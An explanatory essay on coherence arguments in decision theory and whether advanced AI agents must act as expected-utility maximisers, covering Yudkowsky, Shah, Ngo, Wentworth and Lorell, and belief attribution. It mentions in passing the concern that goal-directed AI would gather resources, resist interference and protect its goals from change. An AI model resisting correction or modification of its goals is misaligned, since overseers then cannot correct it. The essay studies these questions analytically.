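# Coherence arguments and AI agents with uncertain beliefs

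## What are coherence arguments, and what do they assume about an agent's beliefs?

A coherence argument is an argument that an agent whose choices or beliefs break certain consistency rules will do worse, by its own standards, than it could have done. The rules come from expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty in economics and philosophy. An agent that maximises expected utility assigns each possible outcome a utility, which is a number for how much it wants that outcome. It then works out how probable each outcome is under each available action, and takes the action with the highest probability-weighted average utility. Economists, statisticians and philosophers developed the main results between the 1930s and the 1950s. AI safety researchers later used them to predict the behaviour of machines not yet built. They reasoned that if a very capable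 AI system does not waste what it values, it will act like an expected utility maximiser, whatever else is true of it.

### Paying to go in a circle

The usual first example is a taxi ride. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and an early writer on AI risk, adapted it from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro for *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital. Suppose an agent prefers being in San Jose to San Francisco, Berkeley to San Jose, and San Francisco to Berkeley, each strongly enough to pay $50 for a taxi. It starts in San Francisco with $500 and rides to San Jose, then to Berkeley, then back to San Francisco. It has spent $150 to end up where it started, and it would still be willing to pay for the same trip again.

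Decision theorists call this a money pump. One option dominates another when it is at least as good in every possible world and better in at least one, and strictly dominates it when it is better in every one. Staying at home strictly dominates the round trip. The argument doesn't determine which city the agent ought to like best, because an agent with any of the six strict rankings of the three cities would have avoided losing the $150.

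The example assumes that the agent consistently wants money, or something money buys, and that it could have stayed put. It also assumes that being back in San Francisco counts as the same outcome as never having left. Finally, the agent must know where the taxis go, an assumption that is easy to miss because it is so natural here.

### Lotteries with known odds

The taxi loop involves no chance at all. The result that brings chance in is a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947. It starts from a set of outcomes, exactly one of which will happen. A lottery gives each outcome a probability, and the probabilities add up to 1. The theorem concerns an agent's preferences between lotteries, and it has four axioms:

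- **Completeness.** Given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity.** If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- **Continuity.** If it prefers A to B and B to C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good to it as B.
- **Independence.** If it prefers A to B, it still does when both come with the same chance of getting some third thing instead.

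An agent's preferences satisfy all four exactly when there is a utility function u over outcomes such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected value of u. The zero and unit of u are arbitrary, as with temperature scales.

The theorem shows only that one number per outcome is enough to reproduce all of the agent's preferences. A coherence argument adds that an agent loses something by breaking an axiom. For transitivity, the evidence is the taxi loop. The claim is disputed for completeness, and *There are no coherence theorems* argues against it. For independence, Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) gives an example adapted from a puzzle named after the economist Maurice Allais. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but most also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. If the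 utility of getting nothing is 0, the first preference requires u($1m) > 0.9 × u($5m). The second requires 0.45 × u($5m) > 0.5 × u($1m). Doubling both sides gives 0.9 × u($5m) > u($1m), which contradicts the first inequality, so no utility function over sums of money fits both preferences.

Yudkowsky shows how an agent with these preferences can lose money. A coin toss decides whether the agent gets nothing or plays one of the first pair of gambles. A switch, initially set to the certain $1 million, determines which one. Before the toss, the agent has a 50% chance of $1 million or a 45% chance of $5 million, depending on the switch, so it pays a penny to move the switch to the $5 million gamble. If the toss lets it play, it now faces a choice between a certain $1 million and a 90% chance of $5 million, so it pays another penny to move the switch back. The agent would have been better off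 leaving the switch alone, whichever way the coin fell.

In this setup, the probabilities are part of the lottery's description. The 90% is given, so the agent has no opinion about it that could be mistaken or differ from an observer's. This fits a casino game, where the odds are known, better than it fits an agent in an unfamiliar building, which has to estimate them.

### Getting the probabilities out of the choices

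The statistician Leonard Savage removed the given probabilities in 1954. His theory has states of the world, of which the agent does not know which is true, outcomes the agent cares about, and acts, each of which assigns an outcome to every state. The philosopher Thoma introduces the set-up with someone wondering whether to live on a boat:

| | Boat is seaworthy | Boat is not seaworthy |
|---|---|---|
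| Move aboard | A dry home afloat | A home afloat, damaged by storms |
| Remain ashore | Life as usual | Life as usual |

The agent is not told how likely the boat is to be seaworthy. Savage proposed inferring her probability from her preferences between acts. If she would rather bet on the boat being seaworthy than bet on it not being seaworthy, for the same prize, she thinks it is more likely seaworthy than not. Bets on tosses of a coin she treats as fair give a more precise estimate. Suppose she would rather bet on the boat being seaworthy than on at least one head in two tosses (75%), but would rather bet on at least one head in three tosses (87.5%) than on the boat. Her probability that the boat is seaworthy is then between 75% and 87.5%, and bets on longer runs of tosses narrow the range.

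For this to work, her preferences must satisfy more axioms than von Neumann and Morgenstern require. She must rank all acts, transitively. If two acts give the same outcome in some states, that shared outcome must not affect her choice between them. She must rank outcomes the same way whichever state obtains, and which event she prefers to bet on must not depend on the prize. Without such conditions, she might prefer the first bet only because she would enjoy the prize more if the boat were sound. The remaining axioms are technical. Savage derived from these axioms a unique probability function over states and a utility function, unique up to the choice of zero and unit, such that she always prefers the act with the higher expected utility. Savage therefore derives both probabilities and utilities from choices, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern take the probabilities as given.

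An observer needs to see many choices to infer both an agent's beliefs and her utilities. Suppose the observer sees only that she moved from her home town onto a boat. With utilities of 10 for a dry boat, 6 for life as usual and 0 for storm damage, the move makes sense if she thinks the boat is more than 60% likely to be seaworthy. But it also makes sense if she thinks the boat is only 30% likely to be seaworthy and finds her home town so dull that life as usual has a utility of 2. Savage distinguishes between these explanations by assuming that she has preferences over every act one could define, including an act that brings storm damage precisely when the boat is seaworthy. Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson report in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* that some philosophers regard such nonsensical acts as the main problem with Savage's result.

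Steele and Stefánsson also note a more basic worry, that the probabilities and utilities Savage derives need not be the agent's actual beliefs and desires, since her preferences could satisfy the axioms for unrelated reasons. They still think beliefs and desires are the best explanation of such orderly preferences. For some purposes, the difference may not matter. *Revealed Rationality* (2026), a paper on applying such axioms to AI models, treats it as an advantage that a tester can check a model's choices for consistency without first deciding which probabilities or utilities the model should have. It too notes that classical systems like Savage's concern preferences over a very rich range of options.

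### Acting over time, with and without a full view

Both theorems are about preferences at a single moment. AI systems act repeatedly, so we need a few more terms to apply the theorems to them. The taxi traveller example can illustrate these terms.

A world state is a complete description of the world at one moment. If the world contained only the traveller, "in San Jose with $450" would be a world state. A world history is the whole sequence of world states and actions from beginning to end. One example is San Francisco with $500, a ride, San Jose with $450, a ride, and Berkeley with $400, where the traveller stays. A policy is a rule that specifies what the agent does after every possible sequence of observations, including sequences that never occur. For example, "ride as far as Berkeley and stop, but walk home if a taxi breaks down" is a policy, and the part about walking home belongs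 to the policy even if no taxi ever breaks down.

A Markov decision process, or MDP, is a model of sequential choice in which the agent sees the whole current state. The agent picks an action, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and that action. For example, a taxi from San Francisco might reach San Jose nine times in ten and otherwise break down before leaving. The traveller always knows their current location but cannot be sure where the next ride will end.

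In a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, the state is hidden and the agent gets only partial evidence about it. Suppose the traveller falls asleep in the taxi and wakes at an unmarked kerb. It thinks the kerb is equally likely to be in Berkeley or San Jose, and these even odds are its prior. It sees fog, and it believes fog covers Berkeley on 60% of mornings and San Jose on 20%. Bayes' rule gives a posterior probability for Berkeley of (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2), which is 75%. Changing probabilities this way is called Bayesian updating. The agent's world model consists of its probabilities for which state it is in, what its actions lead to and what it will observe. Two travellers who want the same things but have different world models may act differently at that kerb.

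### Yudkowsky's claim

Yudkowsky claims that sufficiently optimised AI agents will appear coherent. He starts from the idea, illustrated by the taxi and the switch, that an incoherent agent has some course of action that leaves it visibly worse off than an alternative would. He argues that strong and general optimisation tends to remove such behaviour when the better alternative takes little computation to find. This doesn't require anyone to aim at rationality. Programmers may object to an AI that spends their money on circular taxi rides, reinforcement learning may penalise the rides, or the agent may notice the loss and change itself. He concludes that the resulting agent will look to humans as if it has consistent probabilities and a consistent utility function. He intends the argument to support the consistent probabilities too, partly through betting arguments known as Dutch books.

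Yudkowsky's claim is weaker than its title suggests. He acknowledges that perfect coherence requires more computation than any real machine can perform. He argues only that humans will not be able to predict a large and specific incoherence in an advanced agent. The exceptions he allows include inconsistencies that do not make the agent worse off and systems that get their power from running fixed algorithms with large amounts of computation. He also warns against letting a safety plan depend on the claim.

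His second step requires more than a possible loss. Katja Grace argues in AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) that an agent will reform itself only if it can detect the inconsistency, faces a realistic enough chance of loss to bother, regards the loss as a reason to change, and can alter its own preferences. Grace concludes that there is some pressure towards coherence, but that nobody can say much about how strong it is.

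### Shah's reply

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, raised a different objection in 2018. He argued that even if advanced agents will look like expected utility maximisers, this doesn't rule out any behaviour, because every policy maximises expected utility for some utility function.

The proof is a recipe. Take any policy. Let h stand for everything that has happened so far, observations and actions included, and let a be an action the agent might take next. Define

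U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and U(h, a) = 0 otherwise,

and add up the scores over time. Over ten steps the policy scores 10, the most that anything can score. An agent that departs from it even once scores 9 or less. So the policy maximises U. (If the process can end early, an agent might depart from the policy just to keep it running and collect more points. Giving 0 for every step after a first departure closes that gap.) The circling traveller comes out as a flawless maximiser of a utility function that awards a point for each ride.

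Shah gives the example of a robot that only twitches, with its motors driven by a random number generator. Once the numbers are fixed, so is the sequence of twitches, and an observer can construct a utility function that ranks that sequence highest. Nobody can pump the robot for money, because it has no preferences in the ordinary sense to exploit. It also doesn't gather resources or protect itself so that it can keep twitching. If it breaks down, the observer only has to choose a utility function that ranks breaking down at that moment highest. But the worry about expected utility maximisers was about machines that gather resources and resist interference. Shah calls such behaviour goal-directed and concludes that coherence does not imply it.

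In AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace acknowledges that any behaviour fits some utility function, and that others had noticed this before Shah. Ronny Fernandez accepts this too, in a *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, and extends it to every object in the universe. A rock, for example, perfectly maximises the function that assigns 1 to whatever the rock in fact brings about. Fernandez replies that calling something a maximiser is only sometimes a useful way to model it, and that where it is useful, the thing will seem goal-directed. That is plausible, but it is an argument from usefulness rather than coherence. Similarly, Shah agrees with the objection that no one would build the twitching robot, but points out that this is a fact about the people who build machines, which doesn't follow from any coherence theorem.

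The recipe doesn't depend on the agent's beliefs. The policy receives its point at every step however the world responds, so it is optimal under every world model.

### What the observer is free to choose

Shah's recipe works because it lets utility attach to entire histories. In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), Richard Ngo observes that Yudkowsky must have meant preferences over world states instead, since a traveller who likes histories with round trips in them makes no mistake by going in circles. But no coherence theorem requires preferences to be over world states, and some sensible goals are not. Ngo's example is wanting to write a book that someone reads every year for a thousand years. The state of the world at any single moment may not contain enough information to settle whether the author succeeded. Even the traveller who returns to San Francisco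 is slightly older and remembers the trip, so strictly speaking it has not returned to the same state. An observer can therefore choose what counts as an outcome, and a permissive enough choice makes any behaviour coherent. A stricter choice constrains behaviour more. When the agent sees the whole state and cares only about the final one, some policies fit no utility function except one that is indifferent between the outcomes at stake.

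The observer may also choose which preferences to attribute to the agent. *Consistencies as meta preferences* describes a person who lives in Berkeley, works in San Francisco and likes to spend weekends in San Jose. This person has good reason to pay to travel between the three cities each week.

The third matter is what the agent believes, which is the main subject here. Suppose the observer settles the other two by assuming that the traveller cares only about how much money it ends up with, not which city it is in or which route it takes. It still pays $50 three times and finishes in San Francisco $150 down. But it may have believed that each ride carried a 50% chance of a $200 refund, which would make each ride worth $50 on average after the fare. Given that belief, the traveller took three good bets and lost them all, which it would have expected to happen one time in eight.

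## When an agent sees the whole state of the world, is any behaviour ruled out?

The traveller looks rational because it believed in refunds. To find out how much of the difficulty comes from belief, suppose an agent sees the whole state of the world at every step and knows exactly what each of its actions will do. An observer can then rule out some behaviour, but only after placing fairly strong limits on what the agent may care about.

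### Working backwards from the end

AI alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell proved a simple result of this kind in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024). Their proof uses dynamic programming, a standard technique that works backwards from the end of a problem. A related post, *Coherence of Caches and Agents*, explains the technique with a number game.

The player holds a whole number from 0 to 99 and has ten turns. On each turn the player may add 2, subtract 1, double the number if it is divisible by 5, or use a move that halves an even number and turns an odd number n into 3n + 1. A move that would take the number outside the range does nothing. A table gives every number a utility, and the player scores only the utility of the final number.

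Suppose each number is worth itself. A player who holds 97 with one turn left can add 2 and finish on 99, so holding 97 at that point has a value of 99. Once every number has a value with one turn left, the player can work out the values with two turns left, and so on back to the start. From 23, for example, the available moves lead to 22, 23, 25 and 70. The value of holding 23 at time 5 must therefore equal the largest of the values of holding 22, 23, 25 and 70 at time 6. In general,

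V(s, t) = the largest V(s′, t + 1) among the states s′ that the agent can reach from s in one step,

and at the final time T, V(s, T) is just the utility of s. This is a form of the Bellman equation. The scoring table enters only at time T. At every earlier time the equation is the same whatever the player wants, so it is possible to check for coherence without knowing the goal.

A system can choose by stored values that break this equation and still maximise a utility function over end states. For example, adding 1 to every stored value for time 6 breaks the equation but changes no choice. *Coherence of Caches and Agents* therefore goes a little too far when it infers that such a system does not maximise any utility function over end states. The post then uses a safer test, which is to check whether any values that obey the equation would fit the agent's policy.

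### The theorem and its proof

Wentworth and Lorell use a deterministic MDP, in which each action leads to one known state. The agent chooses each action using only the current state and the time. They allow only final-state utility, meaning a utility function that depends on the world state at the final time T and not on how the agent got there.

Every policy is optimal for the uniform utility function, which gives all final states the same value. By the theorem, some policies are optimal for no other utility function over final states.

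The simplest example is an agent that never moves. Suppose it is in a house with three rooms and can go from any room to any other at every step. When it starts in the kitchen, it could have ended in the study, so the kitchen must have at least as much utility as the study. The same reasoning applies when it starts in the study and could have ended in the kitchen, so the two rooms must have equal utility. This holds for every pair of rooms, so all three have equal utility.

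The general proof has four steps.

1. A policy is optimal exactly when, at every step and from every state, it moves to a reachable state with the highest value V.
2. Suppose that from either of two states at time t − 1 the agent could move to A or to B. The policy moves to A from one of them and to B from the other. If it is optimal, the first choice requires V(A, t) ≥ V(B, t) and the second requires V(B, t) ≥ V(A, t), so the two values are equal.
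3. If the policy is optimal, V(A, t) is the utility of whichever final state the policy reaches from A. Call that state X, and let Y be the final state it reaches from B. Then X and Y have equal utility.
4. Other pairs of choices may force Y and Z to be equal, and so on. If these equalities link all the final states, the utility function must be uniform.

Wentworth and Lorell call the pattern in step 2 an inconsistent revealed preference. A revealed preference is a preference that an observer infers from an agent's choices alone. They also argue the converse, that if such inconsistencies don't link all of a policy's final states, the policy is optimal for some non-uniform utility function. To build one, they group the final states that must have equal utility, rank the groups by which ones the policy chooses over others, and use each group's rank as its utility.

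The ranking works only if it contains no loops. Wentworth and Lorell reply that a loop would be another inconsistency. That is reasonable, but it broadens the definition in step 2, because a policy can go round a loop without reversing itself on any pair.

*Coherence of Caches and Agents* gives the example of an agent that swaps foods in a cycle. If it holds a cookie at time 1, it always swaps it for a carrot at time 2, even though it could keep the cookie. It likewise swaps a carrot for a pizza and a pizza for a cookie. What these swaps imply depends on how the agent chooses between options it values equally.

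Suppose the agent picks at random whenever two options have the same value. Then if it always chooses one option over another, the chosen option must be worth strictly more. So the carrot is worth more than the cookie, the pizza more than the carrot, and the cookie more than the pizza. That would make the cookie worth more than itself, so no values fit the policy.

Suppose instead that the agent may break ties however it likes. Then each food need only be worth at least as much as the one it replaces, so the policy fits a utility function, but only one that gives all three foods the same value. Other outcomes can still have different values. If there is a fourth outcome, a burnt dinner, and the agent never ends up with it when it has an alternative, then a function that gives 1 to each of the three foods and 0 to the burnt dinner fits the whole policy, and the agent counts as maximising a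 non-trivial utility function even though its choices among most of the outcomes are circular.

### What happened to the money pump?

This proof involves no trader and no loss of money, which Wentworth and Lorell count as an advantage. Critics of coherence arguments often object that no one will exploit an inconsistent agent in practice, but the theorem requires only that the agent face choices.

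The toy theorem, however, assumes much of what von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem was meant to establish. They start with preferences and derive a utility function from them, whereas the toy theorem starts with utilities over final states and identifies the policies that fit them. It also has no notion of waste. A taxi traveller who always takes the next taxi becomes $50 poorer at every step. If the world state includes the traveller's money, that policy is optimal for a final-state utility function that assigns higher utility to having less money, so the theorem does not rule out the standard example of incoherence.

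To fault the traveller, the observer has to add an assumption that the theorem doesn't supply. If the observer assumes that only the city matters, the rides form a cycle like the cookie one, and the three cities must be equally good. If the observer assumes that more money is better, the rides are a waste.

### When the constraint disappears

The result also depends on there being no reward before the end. If the cookie has a final utility of 5, the carrot 0 and the pizza 10, and every swap earns a reward of 11, then swapping the pizza for the cookie brings 16, against 10 for keeping the pizza. The other two swaps also score higher than not swapping, so the circular policy is now the best one. Wentworth and Lorell themselves point out that a large enough immediate reward can always outweigh whatever comes later. Shah's construction, which awards a point for each action the policy takes, works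 the same way.

A reply in the comments on *Coherence of Caches and Agents* gives the general form. For any values V, even ones that violate the original equation, we can set the reward for moving from s to s′ at time t to V(s, t) − V(s′, t + 1). (The formula in the reply has the sign reversed.) The reward for each move plus the value of the next state then equals V(s, t), as the equation with rewards requires. This makes all moves from a state equally good, but if we deduct a point for every move the policy would not make, that policy becomes the only optimal one.

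The constraint also disappears if states record how the agent reached them. One reader of the theorem illustrated this with a building that has two doors and two prize rooms, A and B. From either door the agent can reach either room. A policy that goes to room A from the front door and to room B from the side door has an inconsistent revealed preference, so the rooms must be equally good. But suppose that going straight ahead leads to A from the front door and to B from the side door, and that the final state includes a record of the route. An observer can then add 3 points to any final state in which the agent went straight. If room A is otherwise worth 2 and room B is worth 1, the four final states score as follows:

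| | Ends in room A | Ends in room B |
|---|---|---|
| Entered by the front door | 5 | 1 |
| Entered by the side door | 2 | 4 |

Now the policy is optimal at both doors. "Room A by the front door" and "room A by the side door" are different final states, so the agent never faced the same choice twice.

The final state can also reveal an agent's history without anything deliberately recording it. If an agent always starts at the same point in a set of corridors that branch and never rejoin, only one path leads to each end. For any policy, we can then give each end a utility of minus the number of times an agent must depart from the policy to get there. Following the policy from any junction adds no further departures, so it is optimal everywhere. This is Shah's construction again, applied to the final state instead of the history. The theorem can rule out behaviour only where different paths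 lead to the same state.

Even where paths meet, a single run of the agent is not enough to show an inconsistency. Step 2 of the proof compares what the policy does in two different states at the same time, and in one run the agent is in only one of them. Whatever the agent does, its run is optimal under a utility function that gives 1 to the final state it reached and 0 to every other state. The observer must restart the agent from other states or learn the policy in some other way.

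### States or histories?

Ngo had run into a similar difficulty in 2019. Yudkowsky's claim is about behaviour observed over time, but the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms don't directly apply to such behaviour. Ngo therefore considers two new definitions of coherence in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*.

On the state-based definition, the outcomes are world states, one of which occurs at each step. Behaviour is coherent if the choices fit some consistent preferences over lotteries between states, and a matching utility function satisfies a Bellman equation. The utility of a state is then a fixed amount for being in it plus the expected value of the best course of action from there. Unlike Wentworth and Lorell, Ngo lets the agent value states along the way. The past matters only for what it reveals about the present and future.

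The history-based definition treats entire world histories as outcomes. Shah's construction then makes every set of observed choices coherent, so coherence can rule out behaviour only if it is defined over states.

Ngo finds three problems with that. One is that no coherence theorem requires an agent to keep the same utility function over time. He doesn't pursue this objection, since the more capable an AI is of achieving its goals, the more reason it has to protect them from change.

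Ngo gives more weight to the goals that the state-based definition excludes. One example is the book meant to find readers for a thousand years. Shah suggested another to him: a musician who wants to play a great song in full, and would not be satisfied to play the last note while falsely believing they had played the rest. Ngo thinks that people who follow moral rules or try to act virtuously also care more about histories than states, and that almost everyone does some of the time. The same is true of the AI services that the researcher Eric Drexler has proposed, which keep within limits on time and resources. *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, by Shah, likewise concludes that there is no reason to assume an AI system's utility function will be over snapshots of the world.

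The remaining problem is that nobody, including the traveller back in San Francisco, returns to exactly the same state. People usually ignore the differences. If someone refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later, an onlooker will call that inconsistent, even though the second ice cream comes with a memory of having refused the first. But no coherence theorem rules out an agent that cares enormously about that memory.

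Ngo includes memories in the state because an agent may sensibly go from a good place to a bad one and back again to learn something, and without memory the detour looks pointless to an observer. But when the state includes memories, the paths never rejoin. The real world then resembles the branching corridors, where the toy theorem rules out no behaviour.

Ngo concludes that the claim about advanced agents can be both true and informative only if outcomes are sorted by the features humans find important, excluding features that extend over time. He argues that the mathematics then no longer supports the prediction, and that it would be better to talk about goal-directedness, which is openly a matter of judgement. He later added a note to the post saying he was no longer confident that the two definitions were useful, though he still stood by the overall argument. That doubt does not affect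 his objection about returning to the same state, because the objection applies equally to Wentworth and Lorell's setting, which uses neither definition.

### How finely may an observer divide outcomes?

Philosophers and decision theorists had discussed much the same problem for decades. In *Decision Theory*, Lara Buchak retells John Broome's example of Maurice, whose preferences run in a circle even though each one makes sense. Offered Rome or mountaineering, he chooses Rome because mountains frighten him. Offered home or Rome, he stays at home because Rome bores him. But offered home or mountaineering, he goes mountaineering because he does not want to be a coward.

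The natural remedy is to divide "home" into two outcomes: staying at home when the alternative was Rome, and staying at home when the alternative was mountaineering. Maurice can then rank home-instead-of-Rome first, followed by Rome, mountaineering and home-instead-of-mountaineering, so his preferences no longer form a circle. Labelling a prize room with the door the agent used works the same way. The new ranking also implies a preference between the two ways of staying at home, which no real choice could test. Buchak points out that if the theorist may divide outcomes as finely as possible and fill in such untestable preferences at will, no agent can violate the axioms.

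The remedy applies to gambles too. Some defenders of expected utility answer Allais's puzzle by distinguishing winning nothing with regret, after turning down a certain prize, from winning nothing without regret. *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2021) quotes several early complaints, including the decision theorist Howard Raiffa's remark in 1968 that "no longer is zero the same as zero". The psychologist Amos Tversky wrote in 1975 that without limits on how to interpret outcomes, the theory becomes empty, both as a description of behaviour and as a standard for it. Baccelli and Mongin add that the regret story is usually incomplete, because someone who takes the certain prize can also feel regret if the draw would have won them the larger one.

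Three philosophers have proposed limits on when two outcomes count as different. For Broome, they differ only if the difference makes it rational to prefer one to the other. For James Dreier, whose *Rational preference* (1996) explores decision theory as an account of practical rationality, they differ only if the agent actually prefers one. Philip Pettit distinguishes outcomes by the properties that the agent likes or dislikes. Dreier is sympathetic to the view, associated with David Hume, that reason doesn't determine what to want. Broome's rule is hard to reconcile with that view because it lets the theorist declare some preferences irrational in themselves.

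Dreier also objects that a clever theorist can excuse an agent's choices by inventing an unusual preference that the agent doesn't have. If Maurice doesn't care what he turned down and hasn't noticed that his preferences are circular, then he is inconsistent. Baccelli and Mongin judge Dreier's rule the best of the three but doubt that it is easy to apply. The theorist has to establish that the agent distinguishes the outcomes, and then that it ranks them in the proposed way. Dreier suggests asking the agent. That would probably work with Maurice, but Baccelli and Mongin doubt that someone facing Allais's gambles could say whether regret makes winning nothing in one gamble a different outcome from winning nothing in another.

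Besides the agent's choices, each of these rules requires either a judgement about what is reasonable or knowledge of the agent's mind. The axioms don't determine what counts as an outcome, though they do constrain behaviour once that is fixed.

### Goals that lie far in the future

Wentworth and Lorell think that people who object that any system maximises some utility function usually misunderstand coherence. (They exempt Shah, who they say knew the point was misleading on its own and was using it to make a different one.) In their view, the question has always been whether a system maximises utility over some specific thing, and the interesting case is an agent that acts now to influence something much later.

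They compare this to electric fields. A suitable arrangement of charges can produce any field, so no pattern is impossible. But in empty space away from the charges, a field must satisfy strict equations. Similarly, an agent can behave in any way close to the things it directly cares about, but during a long stretch without anything it values for its own sake, its choices must be consistent with each other. The utility doesn't all have to come at the end, because the result extends to goals with occasional rewards, as long as the gaps between them are long. The result also extends to imperfect policies. If a policy comes within a small ε of the best achievable value, an inconsistent choice between A and B shows that their values differ by no more than about ε.

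This is a good answer to the claim that coherence is always empty. For AI, it implies only that an agent will show this kind of consistency if its behaviour is mostly directed at distant outcomes. The theorem gives no evidence about whether advanced AI systems will be like that.

The condition is also narrow because it concerns only where an agent ends up. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, objects in a comment on *Coherence of Caches and Agents* that the post seems to offer a choice between an agent pursuing a long-term goal and something like a rock. He describes Bob, who wants to get out of debt eventually but also wants always to act with honour. Suppose being out of debt is worth 10 to Bob and committing fraud is worth −12. If he has a job offer, he takes it and pays off the debt. If fraud is the only way out, he stays in debt. Bob chooses solvency over debt in the first case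 and debt over solvency in the second, so by the theorem's standard he must be indifferent between them, although he may spend years working to pay off what he owes.

An observer could describe Bob as consistent by including "has committed fraud" in the final state. This seems reasonable, since people do care about their pasts. But the same step made the agent at the two doors count as consistent, and the more of Bob's conduct the final state includes, the less behaviour the theorem rules out.

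If the laws of physics are reversible, as they appear to be, the exact state of every particle in 2050 in principle fixes everything that happened before, however long ago. One could then describe a wish never to use one's little finger as an extremely complicated wish about air molecules in 2050. Ngo noticed this too, but set it aside, arguing that expectations about AI should not depend on such low-level features of physics.

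At the scale people can measure, different histories often lead to the same result. Suppose an agent cares only about what a record of its conduct contains in 2050. It could behave as it liked for decades and then alter the record, so its goal is about the future. If nobody could ever alter the record, the goal would be about its conduct.

So the reply works best when the observer describes the world coarsely, by the features an agent could plausibly detect. But the theorem requires the agent to see the whole state, and an agent that detects only coarse features doesn't. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that uncertainty about the current state, which would turn their MDP into a POMDP, "completely destroys the proof".

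## How can a belief be found to fit any behaviour?

An uncertain agent acts on what it expects its actions to do, so an observer who doesn't know those expectations can explain any behaviour by attributing suitable ones to the agent. This works even if the agent cares only about the final state and the observer must take the agent's preferences among final states as given.

### A world made to suit the policy

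Suppose there are two possible final states, Good and Bad, with utilities of 1 and 0. Three times, a light shows red or green and the agent then presses the left or right button. A deterministic policy specifies which button to press after every sequence of colours the agent might have seen. There are two such sequences after one light, four after two and eight after three, which makes 14 situations with two options each. So there are 2^14, or 16,384, deterministic policies. A few look purposeful, such as pressing left on red and right on green, but most look random.

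Pick any of them, however senseless, and give the agent this world model:

1. Each colour is the result of a fair coin toss, whatever the agent has pressed.
2. Some hidden part of the world starts out on track, and stays on track as long as the agent presses the button that the chosen policy names.
3. A single wrong press puts it off track permanently.
4. The world ends Good if it is still on track after the third press, and Bad otherwise.

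In effect, the agent believes it is working a combination lock whose combination depends on the lights. The policy is certain to open the lock, so its expected utility is 1. A policy that differs only after one particular sequence of three colours fails when that sequence comes up, one time in eight, so its expected utility is 7/8. A policy that presses the wrong button at an initial red light has an expected utility of at most 1/2. The chosen policy is therefore the only optimal one. If the agent presses a wrong button by accident, nothing it does afterwards makes any difference, so continuing with the policy is still optimal.

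The same method works for any finite number of steps, observations and actions. It also works for a policy that sometimes chooses at random, if every button the policy might press counts as right. In that case, other policies are equally good.

Shah's recipe used a utility function that gave a point for each approved action. Here the approved actions are built into the world model instead, and the utility function is an ordinary one. At the building with two doors, the observer needed the final state to include a record of the route. No such record is needed for the lock, because Good is the same state however the agent reached it. The agent does have to believe that the world keeps track of its presses while it is making them, but it doesn't have to care about them. So limiting utility to final states rules out no behaviour when beliefs are unrestricted. Any final-state utility function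 will do, as long as it gives at least two states different values and the agent may believe that its actions can bring about either.

The coin tosses make every sequence of colours possible. They carry no information about the lock, so nothing the agent sees before the end can be evidence against its belief. Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter have proved related results for agents that learn by Bayesian updating.

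### The eccentric millionaire

In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, Ngo treats the taxi loop as a sign of incoherent preferences over states. This assumes that the traveller knew what the rides would lead to. A belief like the one about the lock can explain the traveller's whole policy, whereas the belief in refunds explained one unlucky trip.

Suppose the traveller cares only about how much money it has at the end of the year. It believes that an eccentric millionaire will then pay $1 million to anyone who has ridden from San Francisco to San Jose, Berkeley and back every day. The taxi rides cost $54,750 over the year, far less than the payment it expects. If the traveller would walk home whenever a taxi broke down, the observer can explain this by supposing it believes the millionaire requires that too.

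Anyone who knows there is no millionaire can predict that the traveller will get poorer. But the rides make sense by the traveller's own standards, because it expects a large profit.

### Choosing the probabilities but not the payoffs

The lock and the millionaire both work because the observer invents consequences for the agent's actions. Suppose instead that the observer has to accept a fixed table, which lists the possible worlds and what each action pays in each of them. The observer may choose only how probable the agent thinks each world is. Here is a small table with three actions:

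| | First world | Second world |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 0 |
| Right | 0 | 1 |
| Wait | c | c |

If the agent gives the first world probability p, Left has an expected payoff of p, Right has 1 − p, and Wait has c. When c is 0.4, no value of p makes Wait the best choice, because p or 1 − p is always at least 0.5. When c is 0.6, Wait is optimal for any p from 0.4 to 0.6.

When c is 0.4, tossing a fair coin to choose between Left and Right is better than Wait in both worlds, because its expected payoff is 0.5 in each. Neither Left nor Right dominates Wait on its own, since each has a payoff of 0 in one of the worlds. Choosing among actions at random with fixed probabilities, as the coin toss does, is called a mixture. In general, if there are finitely many actions and worlds, an action is optimal under some belief exactly when no mixture of other actions strictly dominates it.

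Game theorists call this the Wald–Pearce lemma, after the statistician Abraham Wald and the economist David Pearce. Battigalli (2026) notes in *Justifiability and Dominance* that statisticians already knew the result when Pearce rediscovered it in 1984. *Equivalence between best responses and undominated strategies* extends Pearce's result from finite sets of strategies to compact ones, which can be infinite.

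Half of the proof is easy. If a mixture of actions does better than Wait in every world, it also does better on average, whatever the probabilities. A mixture can't do better on average than the best action in it, so that action also does better on average than Wait.

For the other half, we can use a contest between a defender of Wait, who chooses the agent's probabilities, and a critic, who chooses a mixture of Left and Right. The critic's score is the expected payoff of the mixture minus that of Wait. If the defender chooses first, the best choice is even odds, which limits the critic's score to 0.5 − c. If the critic chooses first, the best choice is the even mixture, which guarantees a score of 0.5 − c in either world. Von Neumann's minimax theorem shows that the order makes no difference to the score in any finite contest of this kind. When the score is positive, as it is for c = 0.4,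 Wait is worse than some alternative under every belief, and one mixture beats it in every world. When the score is zero or negative, Wait is at least as good as any alternative under some belief, and no mixture strictly dominates it. Therefore, if Wait is irrational under every belief, a single mixture beats it in every world.

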